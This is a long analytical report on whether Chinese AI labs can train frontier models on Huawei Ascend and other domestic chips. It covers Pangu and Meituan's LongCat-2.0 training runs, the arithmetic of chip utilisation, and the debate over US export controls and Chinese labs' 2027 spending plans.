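Even if CANN could run every CUDA program unchanged and reach the same utilisation, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 313 days on 2,048 950DTs, compared with 158 days on the same number of H800s, because a 950DT has half the H800's 8-bit speed. Training would take about 70 days on 2,048 B300s. To match the B300s' time, a lab would have to link more than 9,200 950DTs and keep them all running together.

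Price would be a smaller obstacle to using Huawei's chips than a comparison at normal prices suggests, because Chinese buyers can rarely get Nvidia chips at those prices. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a Huawei 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, so the same 8-bit speed costs 2.25 times as much from Huawei. But in October 2026 a Chinese university paid a little over $60,000 each for Nvidia H200s, or about $30,000 per petaflop of 8-bit arithmetic. At Epoch AI's assumed price, a 950DT supplies the same arithmetic for about $20,000.

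The number of chips Huawei can make is a harder limit. One lab's 9,200 chips equal about 3% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so Huawei could supply a few such clusters if it put those customers first, but not the whole industry. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies use more computing power abroad than Huawei's entire output for the year would provide. Better software would make Ascend chips more attractive, which would lengthen the wait for them.

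### If Ascend chips matched Blackwell and were plentiful

Even if Huawei could deliver as many 950DTs as anyone wanted, each as fast as a B300, labs would still have to port their kernels, check numerical accuracy and tune communication. Judging by the Shenzhen team's results with V4, a lab that skipped the tuning would need about three times as many chips. If chips were plentiful, it could at least use the extra ones for a while. It could also give its porting team a large test cluster and try a long training run without delaying its next model.

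The main remaining difficulty would be the time needed for porting. The first port would take more than half a year in SCMP's hard case, and each new model design after that would need some kernel work. The risk that a long run fails would also remain until several labs had completed one. These difficulties would shrink as labs shared code and gained experience, but the limits on manufacturing and memory will probably last for years.

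The evidence suggests that labs that can get Nvidia chips keep using them to pre-train their leading models mainly because of software and doubts about the stability of Chinese chips in long runs. Pre-training one leading model needs only a small part of Huawei's output, yet DeepSeek reportedly tried to train on Ascend chips in 2025 and failed. MiniMax's experience suggests that supply becomes the larger obstacle once a lab has ported its software. Supply also limits how much of the industry's training can move to Chinese chips.

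For inference, supply is the main obstacle. Engineers can usually get a new open-weight model running well on Ascend chips within weeks, but a company that orders the latest chips may wait more than a year for them.

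## Models trained from the start on Chinese chips

DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025, but several other developers say they have trained models entirely on Chinese chips. Most of these models are Huawei's own or much smaller than the leading ones. The main exception is Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which is about the same size as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Huawei's Pangu models

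*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a language model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei pre-trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend NPUs. It is a dense model, which means that every token passes through all its parameters. The run therefore took a lot of computing:

**6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 operations**

That is slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a year later. So by April 2025, months before the news of DeepSeek's failure, Huawei could complete a pre-training run of this scale on its own chips. But a dense model is easier to train in one respect, because it doesn't have to send tokens to experts and back. Huawei's model is also expensive to run, because it needs 3.6 times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3.

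Huawei's main change to the model was meant to keep training stable. The engineers normalised the signals before and after each block of calculations, with a scale that depends on the number of layers. Huawei says this eliminated loss spikes, and that Pangu Ultra was competitive with DeepSeek-R1. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, called the model's performance "competitive albeit not world-leading" in his newsletter, but considered the training run an important proof that Chinese-designed chips could train such a model.

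A month later, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) covered the harder kind of model, in which the parameters are divided among experts. Huawei trained this 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 NPUs. To find a design that suited the chip, the engineers first simulated about 10,000 combinations of model dimensions on the 910B. They checked the simulator against two real runs and found that its times were 10% to 11% too short.

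The best design had 61 layers and 256 experts, and represented each token with 7,680 values. An otherwise identical design with 66 layers trained noticeably more slowly. Wide layers suit Ascend because its arithmetic is fast compared with its memory and links, and a wider layer does more arithmetic for each byte it moves. The engineers also made the matrix dimensions multiples of 256 so that, after the training system splits the matrices among several chips, they still divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that the Cube cores multiply.

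The links between servers were another weakness. Each token goes to eight experts, so sending it directly could mean moving eight copies between servers. Huawei's engineers reduced this to three by first copying tokens between servers and then distributing them over the faster links inside each one. They also spread the layers more evenly across the chips, which reduced the share of time chips spent waiting for one another's results from 19% to 10.5%.

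These and other changes raised utilisation from 18.9% to 30.0%. Throughput rose about 2.4 times, from 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 NPUs to 1.46 million on about 6,000, which is consistent with using 1.5 times as many chips at 1.6 times the utilisation.

Huawei is the only source for most of this, and it has an interest in showing that its chips work. The papers are still good evidence that Ascend chips can pre-train large models, but they are weaker evidence that other labs could do the same, because Huawei could draw on the engineers who designed the chips and wrote CANN. The model that China Telecom and Huawei trained together on 8,192 910Cs is weaker evidence about other labs for the same reason.

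### Small models from Zhipu and ModelBest

Zhipu says it trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. But the model is far too small to test whether a cluster of thousands of chips can run for months.

Shen's June 2026 survey of models trained on local chips also covers BitCPM-CANN, from the Chinese start-up ModelBest. ModelBest's earlier BitCPM models had at most about a billion parameters and limited most weights to three values, so they need few computing resources to run on phones and other small devices. If BitCPM-CANN is a similar size, training it took little computing. Training a one-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of what Pangu Ultra took.

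### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026, thirteen days after Shen wrote that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. According to Shen's *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (2026), the company said it had used Chinese chips for both pre-training and inference. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model so far to complete full training on Chinese-made chips.

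LongCat-2.0 is almost the same size as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which makes the two unusually easy to compare.

| | LongCat-2.0 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | about 48 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | more than 35 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Operations | about 1.0 × 10^25 | about 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Chips | more than 50,000 Chinese chips | probably 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips |

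Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, puts the number of training tokens at more than 35 trillion, while 杨 (2026), in the launch report *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, puts it at more than 30 trillion. At 30 trillion, the run would have taken about 8.6 × 10^24 operations.

Meituan has not named the chip or its maker. In the model card, it says only that it trained and deployed the model on "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work). But Meituan also said it used HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between Ascend chips, so Huawei is the likely supplier.

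Two technical details suggest that Meituan used Ascend chips from a generation before the 950. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang et al., 2026), Meituan's paper on the model's attention method, describes accelerators that read memory in pieces of 512 bytes, the size used on Ascend chips before the 950. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's technical blog, reports that the superpods contained up to 48 servers, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix384. This is not proof, and the machines in the attention paper may not be the ones Meituan used for the main run.

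### How Meituan kept the run going

Hardware faults are a much bigger problem with 50,000 chips than with 2,000. If each chip stopped the run once every five years on average, as in the earlier example, a run on 50,000 chips would stop about every 53 minutes. 杨 reports that Meituan reduced its daily failure rate by more than 70% by handling communication errors better, recovering automatically and letting the run continue with more or fewer chips. On the same assumption, a 70% reduction would lengthen the average time between stops to nearly three hours.

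Some faults, such as a single flipped bit in memory, silently give wrong numbers without stopping the run. Like DeepSeek, Meituan therefore wrote deterministic kernels, which give exactly the same result every time they run on the same input. Engineers can run such a kernel twice and treat any difference as a sign of faulty hardware. Meituan could build on earlier work, since *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on the model's 560-billion-parameter predecessor, already had sections on deterministic kernels and fault detection.

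Long sums were another source of error. According to Tabbit, Meituan added numbers in pairs, then added the results in pairs, and so on. With this method, each of 1,024 numbers goes through ten additions, while adding them one after another would take the first number through 1,023. The pairwise method reduces rounding error and keeps the order of additions fixed.

Memory was tight, so the training system discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later, and moved other data off the chips when they ran out of space. The model's design made this harder because about 135 billion of its parameters form a lookup table indexed by short sequences of tokens. Lookups take almost no arithmetic, but the table takes a lot of memory, and Meituan had to add a separate way of dividing it among the chips.

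Tabbit reports that linking servers into superpods improved pre-training throughput by about 30%. 杨 reports that better scheduling, memory use and control of the chips' cores raised utilisation 1.5 times. Meituan also says that pre-training had no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes, as DeepSeek said of V3. No outsider has checked these figures.

### Attention that suits the chip

Meituan's attention method is the clearest example of how it adapted its model to the hardware. Meituan started from DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a small scoring network called an indexer picks the 2,048 earlier tokens most relevant to the current one. The chosen tokens are scattered through memory, and Zan and colleagues found that their accelerators read scattered data very slowly.

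A core can have about 50 pieces of 512 bytes on the way from memory at once. The data for one token takes up 1,152 bytes, so the core fetches three pieces, or 1,536 bytes, and uses only 75% of them. If it fetches one token at a time, its effective memory speed is a tiny part of the maximum:

**(3 ÷ 50) × (1,152 ÷ 1,536) = 4.5%**

Meituan's solution was to choose half the tokens in advance. Each token always attends to the first 16 tokens of the text and the latest 1,024. These lie next to each other in memory, so the chip can read them quickly. The indexer picks only the other 1,024. The risk of missing something important is fairly small, because these fixed regions received about 83% of the attention in an earlier Meituan model.

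This change speeds up more than the reading of data during training. In the backward pass, the cores also have to add gradients back to the scattered locations, and they wait for one another when several try to update the same one. In a test with a context of 128,000 tokens, the attention calculation took 24 milliseconds in the forward pass and 278 in the backward pass, although the arithmetic alone would make the backward pass only two or three times as long. With half the tokens in fixed positions, the times fell to 20 and 166 milliseconds.

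The indexer was slow too, because it had to compare every token with all the earlier ones. Meituan let each pair of neighbouring layers share one set of choices and trained the indexer to serve both. This halved the indexing work with no measurable loss of quality. Sharing among four layers made the model worse on long texts.

Zan and colleagues say these savings made it possible to train LongCat-2.0 on texts of up to a million tokens with a limited computing budget. In their tests on two smaller models, the method performed about as well as full attention. Some of the savings should apply on Nvidia chips, which also read scattered data slowly.

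### Checking the claim with arithmetic

Early copies of the model card said that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours". A later copy says "accelerator-days", which is 24 times as much. The difference is important because the two versions imply very different speeds per chip. For one million accelerator-days, the calculation is:

**1.0 × 10^25 operations ÷ (1,000,000 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 117 trillion operations per second**

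The next table compares several interpretations of "millions" with the 910C's theoretical speed of 707 trillion operations per second. The 910C is only a reference point, since Meituan has not confirmed which chip it used.

| Total chip time | Useful speed needed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Share of the 910C's theoretical speed | Time on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million accelerator-hours | 2,800 | 396% | 20 hours |
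| 5 million accelerator-hours | 560 | 79% | 4 days |
| 1 million accelerator-days | 117 | 17% | 20 days |
| 2 million accelerator-days | 58 | 8% | 40 days |

One million accelerator-hours would be impossible, because each chip would have to exceed even the 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives for Nvidia's GB200. Five million would require 79% utilisation, far above anything Huawei has reported for a model of this kind. At close to ten million, utilisation would fall to about 40%, but the run would have lasted only eight days, and Tabbit says it took more than a month. The original wording was almost certainly a mistake.

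The wording that uses days fits the other evidence. Meituan says the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day, so at full speed it would have needed at most 35 days to process 35 trillion tokens. On 50,000 chips, that is 1.75 million accelerator-days, or about 67 trillion useful operations per second per chip. When DeepSeek trained V3, each H800 performed about 346 trillion. Meituan's 50,000 chips did about as much work as 9,600 H800s.

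If Meituan used 910Cs, utilisation was about 9%. The Shenzhen team that post-trained DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend reached 34%, and at that rate Meituan's cluster could have finished in under ten days. However, the 9% could be too low, because some software counts each of a 910C's two dies as a separate NPU. If Meituan's 50,000 "chips" were single dies, utilisation would be about 19%. The formula also leaves out the computation used for attention, which is a larger share of the total in very long texts.

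Huawei's results suggest Meituan's throughput is realistic. Pangu Ultra MoE processed about 243 tokens per second per NPU, and Meituan's figures work out to about 231, though for a different model and perhaps a different chip.

At 35% utilisation, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Blackwell chips would take about 140,000 chip-days. Meituan used roughly 12 times as many for LongCat-2.0, which involved a similar amount of training. If its chips were 910Cs, their lower theoretical speed accounts for a factor of about three and lower utilisation for a factor of nearly four. Better software and communication between chips could therefore have saved Meituan more chips than switching to hardware with Blackwell's theoretical speed.

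### Who confirms it

Meituan is the only direct source for the claim that it used no foreign chips. Reuters, in a report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, attributed the claim to the company and noted that Meituan did not name the chipmaker. Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX, another Chinese chip designer, quickly confirmed that their hardware supports LongCat-2.0, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026). This means the finished model can run on their chips, but it does not show which chips Meituan used to train it.

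Unemployment Labs reported finding no Nvidia fingerprint in the weights. This supports Meituan's account but doesn't prove it, because a fingerprint only shows how a lab created the starting weights. Meituan seems unlikely to have hidden a fingerprint deliberately, since it released the weights about four months before the fingerprinting method became public.

The claim is probably true. Meituan's attention paper deals with the specific weaknesses of an accelerator that resembles an Ascend chip, and the company describes using Huawei's communication library to handle faults. The throughput it reports also implies rather poor efficiency, which a company would be unlikely to invent. Still, an independent engineer would need the training logs or access to the cluster to confirm the claim.

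### How good LongCat-2.0 is

LongCat-2.0 was close to the leading American models at release, particularly at programming. The table gives some of the percentage scores from Meituan's model card. The first two tests cover work in a computer terminal and changes to real software projects. BrowseComp tests finding obscure facts on the web, GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, and IMO-AnswerBench covers olympiad mathematics.

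| Test | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 70.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 59.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 | 54.2 |
| BrowseComp | 79.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.9 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 94.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 81.8 | 79.5 | 75.3 | 90.0 |

LongCat-2.0 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8 on seven of the model card's ten tests, and lower than GPT-5.5 on seven of the nine with scores for both models. Meituan tested LongCat-2.0 itself but took many of the rival models' scores from their developers, so small differences mean little.

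There is also some evidence from users. A preview became one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers many companies' models. The preview was free for about two months, though, which must have increased its use.

The models in the table are no longer their developers' best. Chinese competitors have also released larger models, such as Kimi K3.1-Pro and MiniMax's M4. By December 2026 LongCat-2.0 was no longer a frontier model, but it was still a strong open-weight one, which is enough to show that Chinese chips can pre-train a model close to the frontier of its time.

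### Why other labs have not followed

Meituan had advantages that most start-ups lack. It has been adapting its systems to Chinese chips since 2023, according to 王 in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*, and it didn't launch its first LongCat model until 2025. It probably had less CUDA code to replace than a lab such as DeepSeek, and more time to replace it before it had to keep a leading model competitive.

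Meituan could also commit a very large cluster to the training run. At $20,000 per chip, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, 50,000 chips would cost $1 billion. That is five to seven times DePue's estimate for the largest Blackwell cluster in his study. Meituan, a large delivery company, can finance this more easily than a young AI lab can, and it can use the chips for other work after the run.

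A start-up could use fewer chips by training for longer. At the speed Meituan achieved, a lab with 10,000 of the same chips would need about 175 days to train a similar model. That is nearly all of the roughly six months between Moonshot's generations of Kimi.

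## Whether US controls speed or slow the switch

US export controls give Chinese labs a reason to switch to Chinese chips, since a start-up is more likely to accept a 175-day training run on them if it can't get Nvidia's. The controls also leave the labs with less computing power, because Chinese manufacturers can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Critics emphasise the first effect and supporters the second.

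### The argument that controls help Huawei

The best-known critic is Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia reinstated as chief executive on 23 November 2026. He has pressed the US government to allow more sales to China, and China Money Network reports his warning that export controls encourage Chinese alternatives that could compete with Nvidia. The full argument has three steps:

1. Controls stop Chinese developers from getting Nvidia chips, so they use Huawei's.
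2. Huawei's chips and software improve as more developers use them.
3. Huawei then competes with Nvidia in other countries.

The first step holds only where the controls work. After 2022, Chinese companies made up for much of the lost supply by renting Nvidia chips abroad, so the controls pushed them towards Malaysian data centres as well as towards Huawei. The November 2026 rule made renting much harder. Analysts who spoke to Kok and colleagues expect Chinese companies to make domestic chips a priority instead of a back-up plan. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said China had learned that it can't depend on the goodwill of individual American executives. Chinese companies may therefore keep a domestic alternative even if Washington relaxes the rules again.

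For the second step, Sun Yongjie (2026) writes in *黄仁勋离职风波冷思考*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, that a new chip matures in stages that each depend on feedback from real use. Its designers have to prove the hardware, adapt the software, run large clusters for long periods and win repeat customers. Sun's example is Meta, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta lost little time because it had automated its maintenance and recovery. Engineers learn what to automate by seeing what fails, so if Chinese labs do their hardest training on Nvidia chips, Huawei's engineers see fewer failures they can learn from.

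But developers improve only the parts of a system they use. A company that runs finished models on Ascend chips helps Huawei find faults in its inference software but doesn't use the backward kernels or need the month-long stability that pre-training requires.

The argument is weakest, for now, on competition abroad. Huawei is looking for foreign customers, but its customers in China already wait more than a year for its latest chips. Huawei could become a serious exporter once production grows. Huang also has a commercial interest in the argument, since Nvidia made billions of dollars selling chips to China.

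### The argument that controls hold China back

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a prominent supporter of controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company urged the US government to tighten them. It said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic competes with those rivals, so it also has a commercial interest in tighter controls. Controls have broad support in Congress too. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to regulate remote access to advanced chips, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

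The case for controls also has three steps, though not every supporter relies on all of them:

1. Beijing would have replaced Nvidia's chips even if the US had kept selling them.
2. Manufacturing limits how many chips China can make, so more demand doesn't produce more of them.
3. Controls therefore take computing power from Chinese labs now and do little to speed up Chinese chipmaking.

Beijing's behaviour supports the first step, since it held back H200s that Washington was willing to license. But the controls may themselves have caused this distrust. Washington had already cut off China's access to several other Nvidia chips, so a cautious government would hardly build its AI industry around the H200. Nobody can observe what Beijing would have done without the controls. The claim is also about the state, whereas Chinese companies wanted the H200s, and some would probably have trained on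 them for years.

The manufacturing limit is much better documented. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, cites sources who say Chinese production can't meet demand. It also says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers because of tighter US rules and is generally steering them towards processes that are many years old. This could reduce supply considerably, since foreign factories were expected to make more than a quarter of Chinese AI chips in 2026.

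US limits on selling finished chips, which Huang objects to, increase demand for Huawei's. The limits on lithography machines, memory and foreign factories instead reduce the number of chips Huawei and its Chinese rivals can make. Washington could in principle relax the first kind and keep the second, which would give Chinese labs more computing power and less reason to use CANN. Demand matters more in the longer run, because guaranteed customers help to pay for new factories. The argument that manufacturing controls slow the switch is therefore strong for 2027 but less certain for 2030.

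The likely loss of computing power is large. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power available to Chinese companies overseas to grow by the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s during 2027. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. If the rule stopped all of that growth, Huawei would need to make additional chips in 2027 equal to about twice its 2026 output to replace it.

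Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that DeepSeek's founder put China's lag behind the US at six to 18 months and blamed it mainly on limited computing power, not on a lack of talent.

Chinese models kept improving under four years of controls. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models had fallen to about 3% by October, the smallest on record. This progress fits both arguments, since Chinese labs may have learned to do without Nvidia, or they may have kept up because they could still rent its chips and distil American models. The traces of Blackwell chips in recent models from four labs suggest that continued access to Nvidia's chips was an important reason.

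People who agree on these facts can still disagree about policy because they care about different periods. A supporter of the controls who thinks the next two years of AI development will matter most may accept a stronger Huawei in 2030 in exchange for a larger American lead now. Someone who expects a long commercial contest may prefer to keep Chinese developers on CUDA.

### Why labs wait and Beijing wants them to move

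Each lab would rather let a rival leave CUDA first, because later labs can reuse the first lab's tools and fixes. The state wants one lab to start and the rest to follow. Suppose there are ten labs, and the first to switch loses six months but saves each of the others one month when they follow. The country saves nine months of work and loses six, but the first lab bears the entire loss.

Even without those savings for others, a lab may choose Nvidia because it is faster. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told AFP that training on Chinese chips "usually takes more time and more engineering". In Sun's hypothetical example, a model takes two months to train on a Chinese cluster and one month on an established Nvidia one. A company competing to release new models quickly may choose Nvidia even if the Chinese chips are cheaper. The state has more reason to accept the delay,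 since it cares about having a secure supply over many years.

Strict US controls could solve this problem for Beijing. If no lab can get Nvidia chips, none can pull ahead by staying with Nvidia, and all of them have a reason to share the work on CANN. This is probably the best reason to take Huang's warning seriously. But under partial controls, like those in place for most of 2026, a lab that finds Blackwell chips abroad gains an advantage over one that has moved to Ascend.

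### How Beijing encourages the switch

Chinese regulators often issue guidance to companies, which is easier to change than a law. Sun cites a *Financial Times* report that in September 2025 the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia workstation card. The companies were buying it again in 2026, so either the regulator had relented or the guidance had little lasting effect. Authorities also reviewed the H20's security and restricted purchases of it.

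In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had required new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. This guarantees Chinese designers some customers, but private labs can still train elsewhere.

Governments also subsidise the switch. That same month, the *Financial Times* reported that provinces including Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. In the earlier example of training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 50% cut would reduce the electricity bill on 910Cs from $1.3 million to about $650,000, close to the $550,000 for Blackwell chips. Stephen Wu of Carthage Capital told AFP that Chinese companies can afford to use more chips because electricity is cheap and the state subsidises the chips.

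ServerNews' *Z.AI построила гигантский ИИ ЦОД исключительно на китайских ускорителях* (2026) reports that China is also preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres across the country. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" policy covers software and very large clusters as well as chips, so the government recognises that hardware alone isn't enough.

None of these measures compensates a lab for the months it would lose by switching to Chinese chips before its rivals. A company can also follow the guidance by using Chinese chips only for inference. Beijing has therefore found it easier to change which chips companies buy than how they train their leading models.

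Sun cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Nvidia shipped about 678,000 data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped about 572,000, up from more than 300,000. Nvidia's shipments therefore fell by about 530,000, while Huawei's rose by about half that number. Other Chinese designers made up some of the difference. These figures fit both arguments, because buyers switched to Chinese chips but Huawei's growth alone didn't make up for Nvidia's decline.

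### Spending plans for 2027

AsiaOne reported on 2 December, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers.

| Company | Planned change | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | May move up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware | Huawei, its largest; perhaps more from Enflame, which Tencent backs |
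| Alibaba | Will move part of a budget larger than Tencent's | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Will move part of its budget | Its own chips, Huawei and Cambricon |

The timing supports Huang's argument, since the companies revised their plans within weeks of the new US rule. But they haven't decided how much to move, and are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. If Tencent lost all access to Nvidia chips, most of what it spends on them would go to Chinese suppliers.

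Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Half of that, about $2.2 billion, would buy roughly 110,000 of Huawei's 950DTs at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. That is about a third of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The real number would be lower because some of the money would go to servers and networking, but Alibaba and ByteDance are also looking for chips.

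The same report gives evidence for the other side. Three sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall below its 2026 level. The companies would have less reason to cut back if Chinese chips could fully replace Nvidia's. The slowdown may be temporary, as EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud growth to return to its earlier pace in 2028.

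The list of suppliers also weakens the claim that controls will strengthen Huawei's platform in particular. Alibaba and ByteDance plan to spend more on their own chips, and Tencent may spend more on Enflame's. If each company tunes its code for a different design, that work will improve CANN less, and China could end up with several small software communities instead of one strong rival to CUDA.

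### The DeepSeek and Zhipu data centres

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Bloomberg attributed the plan to unnamed people in early September. At $20,000 each, 160,000 chips would cost $3.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only twice that number of 950DTs in 2026, so Huawei will probably need to deliver them over a long period.

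If the whole cluster ran at the utilisation in the earlier H800 example, it could do the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about four days, so DeepSeek must want it for much more than one such run, perhaps for larger models, research and serving users. China Money Network says DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. If it does, its engineers will have to fix the parts of CANN that matter for frontier training, which is what we would expect if Huang is right. But DeepSeek made the plan before the November rule and after Beijing had urged it to use Ascend, so supporters of controls can cite the plan as evidence that the switch was coming anyway.

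Zhipu has moved sooner, completing a data centre of about one gigawatt in July that uses only Chinese chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). The original source is again Bloomberg. Zhipu's shares rose 37%, according to Chang's *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (2026). The reports don't name the chips' supplier, so this may not be a Huawei cluster. One gigawatt could power nearly 700,000 chips, almost half of Huawei's production for 2026, if each used as much electricity as a 910C in Huawei's superpod. Only part of the centre was operating in July, and Zhipu probably hadn't filled it with chips.

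Zhipu's case gives Huang's argument some support. The US put the company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025, so it had more reason than most labs to find other chips. But in November it still relied on overseas computing, despite the new centre. Zhipu had hoped to finish training its next leading model, GLM-5.5, by the end of the year. The US rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A lab with a gigawatt of capacity for Chinese chips apparently still needed rented chips, which supports the case for controls.

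Scarcity may also have encouraged Zhipu to build a more efficient model. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

### The nine-month estimate

The nine-month lag that Ahmed linked partly to export controls and immature Chinese chips is based on an estimate that considered only the loss of distillation. In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that their lag behind the best US models, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The newspaper doesn't say how it obtained the estimate, but Reuters is the likely source, since much of the rest of the article matches the Reuters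 report of the same day.

The nine-month figure is therefore a forecast about distillation by one lab, and it doesn't measure how far losing Nvidia chips or moving to CANN would set a lab back. It also describes a worst case. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had started using Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

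Distillation still affects how much the chip controls hurt. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese labs can do with their own computing power, talent and data from what they gain from the US, such as smuggled chips and distilled answers. Distillation saves computing power, so a lab that loses it needs more chips to reach the same level, while the November rule makes chips harder to rent.

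Moonshot's forecast is more useful for judging the chip controls. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing. It has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, The News International reports. The Business Times put the rental price of a B300 at $7.72 an hour in late October. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,200 chips for a year, roughly the number DePue thinks Moonshot used to train Kimi K3.

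This evidence favours supporters of the controls in the short term, because Moonshot expects delays rather than a quick switch to Huawei's chips. But the forecast assumes Moonshot loses all its overseas access, and the US government could still grant some licences. A year between releases would also give Moonshot more time to port its code and less to lose by trying.
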